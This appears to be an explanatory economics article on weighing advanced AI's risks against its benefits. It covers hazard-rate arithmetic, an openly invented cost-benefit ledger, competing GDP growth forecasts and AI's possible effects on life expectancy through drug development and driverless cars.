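# Counting the Benefits of Advanced AI Alongside Its Risks: GDP, Life Expectancy and Cost-Benefit Assessment

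## What a cost-benefit assessment of AI policy has to compare

A cost-benefit assessment of AI policy compares everything people can expect to gain and lose under a policy with what would happen without it. The policy might be a pause in building stronger models, a safety rule, spending on safety research, or a decision to speed up development. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance is not enough*. The method is harder to apply to advanced AI than to most subjects because the possible gains include far faster economic growth and much longer lives, while the possible losses include the death of everyone.

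Policies under discussion include both slowing AI development and avoiding rules that might slow it. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of draft rules called *How to pace the US frontier*. Its options include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 percent a month. The US federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI out of concern that regulation would discourage development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study. The same kind of assessment applies to that position,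 but it has to weigh more growth against possibly more danger.

### The baseline

The baseline is the future people expect without the policy, and that future includes economic growth. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4 percent in the third, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). Those figures already include whatever today's AI contributes, so an assessment of a rule aimed at future models has to start from them.

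The baseline, a world that does not adopt advanced AI, also includes deaths. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), assumes that this world has growth of 2 percent a year and a death rate of 1 percent a year. In a country of 340 million, that is 3.4 million deaths annually. An assessment should count against a pause any of these deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented, even though the pause does not cause them.

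A cost-benefit assessment counts only the difference between the future with a rule and the future without it. Even an enormous danger gives no reason to adopt a rule that leaves the danger unchanged. *The Big One*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007), argues that if no available measure can lower the probability of a catastrophe, the best amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. If a measure can remove the danger cheaply, the right sum may be far below the expected loss. The difference also includes how other countries react. A rule that slows American companies may let a rival catch up, or it may slow the rival as well, because, as the AI Futures Project argues, the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

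### Putting uncertain and distant effects on one scale

Since nobody knows which future will occur, assessments use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cutting the probability of an event that would kill 340 million people by 0.1 percentage points counts as avoiding 340,000 expected deaths. No one will ever observe that number, because the catastrophe will either happen or not.

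Economists compare deaths with dollars by using willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. If each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The common American figure of $10 million per life summarizes trade-offs of this kind.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an assessment marks down future benefits and harms. At 3 percent, $100 of output ten years from now counts as about $74 today, and $100 a century from now counts as about $5.

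One-off and annual risks also have to be converted to a common measure before they can be compared. People face a one-off risk once, when a system launches, and an annual risk every year. Both can be expressed using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards can be added over time, but probabilities cannot, because a catastrophe can strike only a world that has survived so far. If the total hazard over a period is H and the period is divided into n short slices, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − H/n)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to a total hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

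The correction hardly matters for small risks, but it does over long periods. In one of Jones's cases, AI carries an annual risk of 1 percent for 40 years, which sums to a hazard of 0.4 and is equivalent to a one-off risk of 33 percent. A modest-sounding limit can also permit a large total risk. If three companies each ran at 1 percent a month for eighteen months, they would build up a combined hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

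### An invented ledger

The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a safety rule lowers US growth by 0.1 percentage point a year for ten years. It also takes 0.1 percentage point off the one-off risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans. Assume the economy produces $30 trillion a year and would stay that size without the rule.

In the first year the country loses 0.1 percent of output, or $0.03 trillion. The loss grows by the same amount each year, reaching 1 percent, or $0.3 trillion, in the tenth. The losses over the ten years total $1.65 trillion. When the rule ends, growth returns to normal, but output stays below the baseline and the country keeps losing $0.3 trillion a year. The rule avoids an expected 340,000 deaths, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. The table counts this entire benefit at the start and applies no discounting.

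| Years since the rule began | Output lost so far ($ trillion) | Value of lives ($ trillion) | Balance ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.4 | +2.95 |
| 10 (rule ends) | 1.65 | 3.4 | +1.75 |
| 15 | 3.15 | 3.4 | +0.25 |
| 16 | 3.45 | 3.4 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 7.65 | 3.4 | −4.25 |

The rule's total costs begin to exceed its total benefits about six years after it ends. An analyst who counts effects over ten years would therefore approve the rule, while one who counts them over thirty years would reject it, even though they agree on every fact about AI.

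When the sign changes also depends on other assumptions. If the analyst discounts the lost output at 3 percent, it changes about eleven years after the rule ends. If the baseline economy grows at 2 percent a year and there is no discounting, it changes after about four. The assumption that the gap in output never closes matters most. If the rule only postpones AI's contribution, and growth then runs 0.1 percentage point faster for a decade until output has caught up, the total loss stops at $3 trillion and the rule passes the cost-benefit test at every horizon. Much of the disagreement over the cost of caution is therefore about whether slower development reduces growth or only delays it.

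The comparison is also inconsistent over long horizons. Many of the people who would bear the lost output in thirty or sixty years are not yet born, and their lost income is counted as a cost while their lives are left out of the benefit. Those lives, if included, can outweigh everything else. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) described a calculation with 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each, which would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world's output. But *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending against catastrophe, even without any special weight on the far future.

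A real assessment was just as sensitive to its assumptions. In a 2004 book that Parson reviewed, the American judge Richard Posner weighed the benefits of a new particle collider against a remote chance that it would start a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Posner first valued the research at $250 million a year, which gave the project a net benefit of $400 million over its life. He then valued the end of humanity at a loss of $600 trillion, with a probability of 1 in 10 million a year. This added a cost of about $500 million and left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Parson replaced Posner's probability with a European laboratory's upper bound of 1 in 500 million, which reduced the cost of the risk to about $10 million and made the collider worthwhile again. Parson thought the exercise was a healthy discipline but doubted that such numbers would settle the decision. That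 doubt was fair, since changing one probability reversed the result.

### Why the two sides are hard to compare

The costs and benefits in the invented ledger take very different forms. Each American gives up about $4,850 over the first decade and about $880 a year after that, through slightly smaller raises. In return, each avoids a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying along with everyone else. Faster AI would bring gradual gains to a great many people, but its worst harm would come all at once. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI could not be reversed, whereas a government can repeal a rule that costs too much. For that reason, the AI Futures Project wants risks to be assessed in advance, without waiting for evidence of failure.

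Expected value ignores this difference. A measure certain to save 340,000 people from ordinary accidents would also be valued at $3.4 trillion. Jones's model likewise treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of human extinction, because each person faces the same odds of dying either way. Jones adds that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that this instinct could justify accepting less risk.

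The calculation also leaves out medical benefits. At Jones's baseline death rate, an advance that cut mortality by a tenth would prevent 340,000 deaths in its first year, exactly the number of expected deaths the rule avoids. If the rule delayed that advance by a year, it would save no lives on net. Counting years of life instead would probably favor the rule, since ordinary deaths fall mostly on the old and a catastrophe would kill people of every age.

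The comparison is also harder because large benefits and large dangers tend to come from the same systems. An AI able to do the work of a million excellent researchers could transform growth and medicine, and the same ability would make it hard to control. Jones calls the two possibilities "correlated", and said more loosely in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, "Maybe those two things go together."

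The correlation between AI's benefits and its risks changes the expected gain. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. Weak AI yields a benefit of 10 and carries no catastrophic risk. Strong AI yields 100 but has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit. The average benefit is 55 and the average risk is 10 percent, so combining the averages gives an expected gain of 49.5. Working through each case separately gives half of 10 plus half of 80, or 45. Combining the averages overstates the gain because it applies the same risk to both cases, when only strong AI, which provides most of the benefit, carries any. It is just as wrong to pair a forecast of explosive growth with a risk estimate from someone who expects AI to stay weak.

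*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and recommends that governments avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. In the invented ledger, such a policy would lose almost no output, so even a tiny cut in risk would justify it. Such policies should come first wherever they exist, but they do not settle whether to adopt a pause or a cap on risk, which work by slowing at least some development.

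### From asteroids to AI

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid impacts, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, but set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they needed decades of further science. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) argued that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could have a high expected value, since the benefit includes all future human lives. The Lifeboat Foundation reported that Matheny's worked example, asteroid defence, came to about $2.50 per year of life saved. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) considered superintelligence, and estimated that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Unlike asteroids, AI could also bring benefits, and from 2023 Jones's models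 compared faster growth and longer lives with the chance that AI kills everyone.

Later models cover whether to adopt advanced AI, when to do so, and how much to spend on safety. Jones's 2023 paper addresses the first question by calculating the highest one-off risk at which society should still adopt the technology. Its conclusion leaves the other two open, noting that safety investment may lower the risk and that it may be best to wait while it does. Jones later studied spending, and Gan's paper is among those that study timing. The answers depend on one another. A risk too high to accept today may be acceptable after five years of successful safety research, and waiting has little point if nobody pays for that research. According to Jones, the calculation of whether to go ahead properly applies only once further delay can no longer reduce the risk.

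## Estimating how much AI adds to GDP

The invented safety rule reduced economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. To replace that figure with a real estimate, an analyst must start with a forecast of how much AI will add to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. These forecasts differ by more than a factor of a hundred. As Harford reported in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points over the next few years. The investment firm ARK Invest thinks 7 percent growth is plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain conditions.

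### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are hard to judge by intuition because they compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to first decide how much richer they expect a country to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that becomes ten times as large in that time grows 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace would make it a hundred times its original size.

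| Growth per year | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

The same gain in output can produce very different growth rates depending on how fast it arrives. If AI doubles output, growth averages 15 percent a year if the doubling takes five years and 2.3 percent if it takes thirty. Two people can therefore agree on how much AI will eventually raise output and still disagree about whether growth will reach double digits.

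### Counting tasks

The simplest method treats the economy as a collection of tasks. An analyst estimates the share of spending that goes to tasks AI will affect and multiplies it by the average cost saving on them. If some work takes up 5 percent of spending and AI cuts its cost by a tenth, that frees 0.5 percent of the economy's resources for other uses. Economists call this a gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

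Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and estimated a gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years. According to the explanatory website Price of Thinking, the calculation assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of American work tasks and that firms could soon automate about a quarter of those at a profit. Together these make up 5 percent of tasks, which implies an average saving of about 13 percent on each. The method multiplies these three fractions, so doubling all of them would make the gain eight times as large.

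Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence on its inputs differently. They estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their separate estimate, based on past technological revolutions, was 0.8 to 1.3 points. According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, US output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 percent a year since, so an extra 0.7 points would restore the earlier rate.

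Better data on the inputs to task accounting now exist. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the tasks in the economy. Workers and firms used it for only about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. In field trials and at leading firms, productivity gains appear to be about 35 to 57 percent where people use AI. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude implies that people become about five times as productive. The gap between these two estimates accounts for much of the uncertainty in task accounting, since time saved in a chat window may not shorten the whole job.

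Task accounting works best for small changes over a few years. It assumes a fixed list of tasks and leaves out new products, extra investment and any effect of AI on research. These omissions matter little if AI remains an office tool, but a great deal if it can replace workers and scientists.

### Models in which growth explodes

In standard growth theory, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because each worker can operate only so many. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. Suppose each dollar of AI systems and robots produces 60 cents of output a year, their owners reinvest half of that output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and its output then both grow by 20 percent a year.

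Growth can also accelerate if AI does research. Better technology makes the machines more productive, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines do more research. A simple model lets the growth rate rise in proportion to output raised to some power ε. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With ε = 0.5, an economy growing at 2 percent would reach that point in 100 years, and one growing at 10 percent would reach it in 20. Real output cannot become infinite, so the date only shows when something outside the model must have stopped the acceleration.

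Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, argue that AI that can broadly replace human labor could plausibly raise growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. People can build more AI workers far faster than they can raise children, and a larger workforce produces more ideas that everyone can use. Output would also jump if automation happened quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

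Such growth might not require AI to do everything. In Epoch AI's model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. Recent progress also makes broad automation seem less remote. Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article, cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length rose from about 11 minutes of a person's work in June 2024 to 12 hours by mid-2026. The computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year.

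The usual reply is that research also requires running experiments, building equipment and waiting for results. In Korinek and colleagues' model, these physical tasks hold research back so much that AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the most extreme scenario. But their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, and they describe the result as probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several economists who reviewed the work said it may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

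### Weak links

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this steady rate to weak links, which are tasks that limit overall production just as the weakest link limits a chain's strength. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive because they still have to decide what to compute.

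In the simplest version, an economy combines an amount E of an easy task with an amount H of a hard task, and its output is 1/(1/E + 1/H). If E and H are both 2, output is 1. If machines then make E infinite while H stays at 2, output rises only to 2.

More generally, if the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy and AI makes them unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Weak links arise when σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent.

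The choice of σ matters much more when AI automates a large share of the economy. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which published Jones's article, reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor. Cognitive labor is half of all economic inputs, yet GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2, but GDP doubles when σ is 0.5. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If σ is above 1, the remaining human tasks would no longer limit output. The formula also holds the amount of human work on those tasks fixed. If displaced workers moved into the other half of the economy and doubled its output, GDP would double again.

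Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure these effects using historical data. They used a ChatGPT research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They found that 87 percent of the productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year. Most of the gain came from moving work to machines that kept improving. They then simulated the future in a model where automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes do not become infinite until around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

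The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that even this fast case assumes automation will come too slowly. The case has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. History cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier technology could do most cognitive work or design the robots to take over physical work. The weak-link model allows explosive growth once machines can do nearly everything, but its supporters' main doubt is that this will happen soon.

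Jones also points out that AI could contribute a great deal even if growth stays at 2 percent, because new ideas have become harder to find and growth might have slowed without each new wave of technology. Growth could rise above 5 percent if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links. Weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner. A system that is superhuman only at programming would add little to GDP, but it could help someone attack the financial system, because damaging one link can stop the whole chain.

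### Scenarios to 2030

Anthropic's scenario paper combines task accounting with weak links and extra investment. It describes three possible futures for the United States without assigning them probabilities. Jones is one of its five authors. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the journal article had reached the proof stage, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026.

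| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

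The productivity figures follow closely from the task-accounting formula. In the modest scenario, workers use AI on 4 percent of tasks, the gain on each is 0.30 in logarithms, and labor earns 60 percent of income. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment. This investment makes the capital stock 2.3 percent larger, and since capital earns 40 percent of income, output rises by about another 0.9 percent.

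The gain in the modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial scenario matches forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and its growth rate would exceed the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. None of the three includes rapid progress in robotics, a financial crisis or a catastrophe.

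In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With the typical respondent's answers as inputs, the model projects that GDP in 2030 would be 10 percent higher than without AI, according to Anthropic. This is close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and their views varied widely. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

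Many economists take the possibility of a much larger change seriously. In July 2026, hundreds of them signed an open letter organized by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). According to AP, the letter warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Acemoglu joined them despite having produced one of the lowest growth estimates. The two positions are compatible because the letter's claim is about what could happen.

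### The argument over double-digit growth

Forecasts from people who work in AI tend to be much higher. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30 percent or more. They also cite the economist Tom Cunningham's compendium of forecasts for 2025 to 2035, in which AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. Growth estimates also matter for risk assessment, because Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* assumed that advanced AI would bring growth of 10 percent.

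Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and that an ordinary textbook model can turn this into explosive growth. Their argument is that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
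2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, and do not shift their money to scarce land, personal care or other things that still need human work.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

The third assumption looks doubtful in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where GDP is a third higher than without AI but total labor income barely changes. Almost all the gain goes to owners of capital, who would have to spend or reinvest it for output to keep rising. The model assumes they do, since it leaves out the effects of weak demand.

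The same scenario suggests that growth may not need the fifth assumption. Growth reaches 15.4 percent even though AI hardly speeds up general research, because rapid automation and investment are enough to produce a burst of growth. Sustaining that pace for decades would be harder. The fourth assumption can lead a cost-benefit assessment to count the same harm twice, if an analyst uses a growth forecast already reduced for cyberattacks and then subtracts the expected damage from them.

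Moll and Imas suggest that insiders may extrapolate from their own surroundings or engage in motivated reasoning. Economists who extrapolate from 150 years of steady growth could be making a similar mistake. The two groups also overlap. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) lists Imas as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, although the piece with Moll gives only personal views.

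Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win the bet even if growth peaked at 12 percent, which would contradict their argument. In their baseline, growth is more than double the historical rate, so slowing AI could be expensive even if they are right.

### Effects measured so far

AI's measured effect on the economy is still small. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America put it at 0.1 percent in May 2026, compared with global growth of 3.5 percent, but predicted that the eventual productivity boom could be ten times as large. Applying the task-accounting formula to Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.3 percent.

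A small effect so far is consistent with every scenario in the table, because the scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The statistics are also hard to interpret. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it includes huge spending on data centers. GDP can also understate AI's wider benefits. For example, companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense, even though the model is an asset they will use for years.

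### Benefits and harms outside GDP

GDP counts what people pay for, so it largely misses free services. If someone asks a free chatbot to draft a contract instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP may fall even though that person is better off. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) that adds an estimate of this surplus to GDP. They offer people money to give up a free service for a period and record the lowest amount each will accept. If 100 million Americans each required $50 a month to give up a chatbot, the service would be worth $60 billion a year to them, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP.

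This method can also mislead. People may demand a lot of money to leave a social network because all their friends use it, even if they wish nobody used it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI could become very good at satisfying desires it helped to create. The amount people would pay for AI, or accept to give it up, would then be poor evidence of how much it improves their lives.

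Some spending raises GDP without making anyone better off than before. When AI makes fraud easier, banks buy more software to stop it, and those purchases count toward GDP even if customers end up no safer than before. GDP also doesn't measure who receives the gains, which matters because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich.

Climate damage from AI is an external cost, a harm that producers impose on others without paying for it. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate. In their slower case, AI resembles earlier information technology and keeps growth in income per person at about 2.1 percent a year. In their faster case, AI resembles a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. With today's weak climate policies, AI adds 0.1°C to warming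 by 2100 in the slower case and 0.8°C in the faster one. The climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower case and about a quarter in the faster one.

These offsets depend heavily on climate policy, and fall to 3.6 percent and 1.1 percent with the best carbon tax in the model. Counting the full climate cost against AI therefore assumes that governments never price carbon adequately. If they never do, a rule that slows AI would also prevent some warming, so its net cost would be smaller than the lost output.

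Much of the extra pollution comes from economic growth itself, so studies of data centers alone would miss it. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Of the environmental studies, 82 percent portrayed AI's effects as positive, but only 11 percent considered indirect effects such as higher consumption. Among studies of specific applications, which are often designed to reduce pollution, 92 percent were positive, compared with 53 percent among studies of indirect effects.

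### The growth that a policy changes

An assessment counts only what a rule changes, so it needs an estimate of the output the rule prevents, which is usually much smaller than AI's total contribution. Anthropic's scenarios give a rough estimate, in 2025 prices, of the output that would be lost in 2030 if a policy delayed all of AI's economic effects by one year.

| Scenario | AI's total contribution in 2030 | Output lost in 2030 from a one-year delay |
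|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.5 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Substantial | $2.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | $5.6 trillion |

The losses would continue in later years as long as AI kept adding to growth. The cost of delay depends much more on the scenario than on the length of the delay. A one-year delay in the extreme scenario costs about twice as much in 2030 as losing AI's entire contribution in the substantial scenario.

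A pause in building stronger models would cost less than a delay that also held back adoption, because firms could keep adopting the models they already had. In the modest scenario, the share of tasks that AI can affect rises from 14 percent in mid-2026 to 20 percent in 2030. If a pause held it at 14 percent while adoption continued as expected, the task-accounting formula implies that the economy would keep 70 percent of the productivity gain. It would keep about 47 percent in the substantial scenario, and only about 16 percent in the extreme one if the gain on each task also stayed near today's level.

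These shares could be too low, because the 14 percent reflects how people used AI in late 2025, not everything existing models can do. They could be too high if firms adopt AI more slowly once it stops improving. On these estimates, an analyst who counted AI's whole contribution as the cost of a pause would overstate that cost more than threefold in the modest scenario, but by only about a fifth in the extreme one.

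## Estimating how much AI could lengthen lives

GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer, which may be advanced AI's largest benefit. To estimate how much longer people could live, an analyst has to judge how far and how soon AI will lower death rates, then convert those rates into years of life. Estimates range from a few extra years to more than a thousand, mostly because people make different assumptions about aging.

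### From discovery to death rates

A discovery in biology does not save lives until a drug based on it has passed trials, won approval and reached patients. Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

The history of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how those years are spent. The disease gradually scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It chose the protein at the end of 2019, and the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, took a dose in September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that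 the company plans to enroll the last of 320 patients by November 2028, follow each for a year, have first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030.

If nothing goes wrong, the drug will have taken nearly eleven years. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it needs 12 to 18 months on average to find a candidate worth testing, instead of the usual two and a half to four years, so AI saves it between one and three years. After that, as chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The weak-link problem applies here too, since even if AI could find a candidate instantly, Insilico would save only another 12 to 18 months.

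Most drugs also fail. The table gives the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for each phase, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports them.

| Trial phase | People tested | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (signs that it works) | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
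| Phase 3 (proof at scale) | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that about 6 percent of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If every drug passed Phase 1, the overall success rate would rise to only 9 percent. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate instead would raise the overall rate to about 13 percent.

So far AI has helped most in Phase 1 trials. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland 2026) compared small companies that used AI with similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for the other companies' drugs. They did about as well as the other drugs in Phase 2, and too few had finished Phase 3 to judge. The Phase 2 result is mildly encouraging, because the pass rate would have dropped if AI were only helping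 weak drugs get through Phase 1. But the sample is small, and drug development across the industry now takes as long as at any time in the past decade, partly because companies are slower to enroll patients.

ProMarket argues that AI investors have concentrated on designing molecules, which was never the main constraint on drug development. AI could save more time and money by working out which proteins drive a disease, or which patients will respond to a drug. Until it does, failures will remain common. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early-stage trial. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. A decision on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, is due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning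 with physics simulations.

The evidence that rentosertib helps patients comes from a Phase 2 trial of 71 people. Those who took 60 milligrams once a day for 12 weeks gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

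Approving a treatment doesn't guarantee that death rates will fall, either. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries. In the 2010s, male life expectancy rose by 77 days a year in the tenth of regions where it was highest and by 59 days a year in the tenth where it was lowest. The lowest tenth had gained 129 days a year in the 1990s. Gains were uneven even across these rich countries, so a new treatment may well reach some places late, or do little there against other causes of death in middle age.

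In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that even AI approaching human-level ability in all areas would not reduce mortality quickly, because treatments would still need long trials and then more time to spread worldwide. These delays also limit how many deaths a short pause in AI development could cause before about 2030. Companies have already found most of the drugs that could reach patients by then, and their trials would continue during a pause. Any additional deaths would come later, from delays to drugs that nobody has discovered yet.

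### Driverless cars

Some of AI's benefits don't require clinical trials. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars had three crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Its cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. The comparison excludes freeways and adjusts for how much of the driving was in the more dangerous parts of each city.

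Waymo did this analysis itself, but an outside study also found a large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin.

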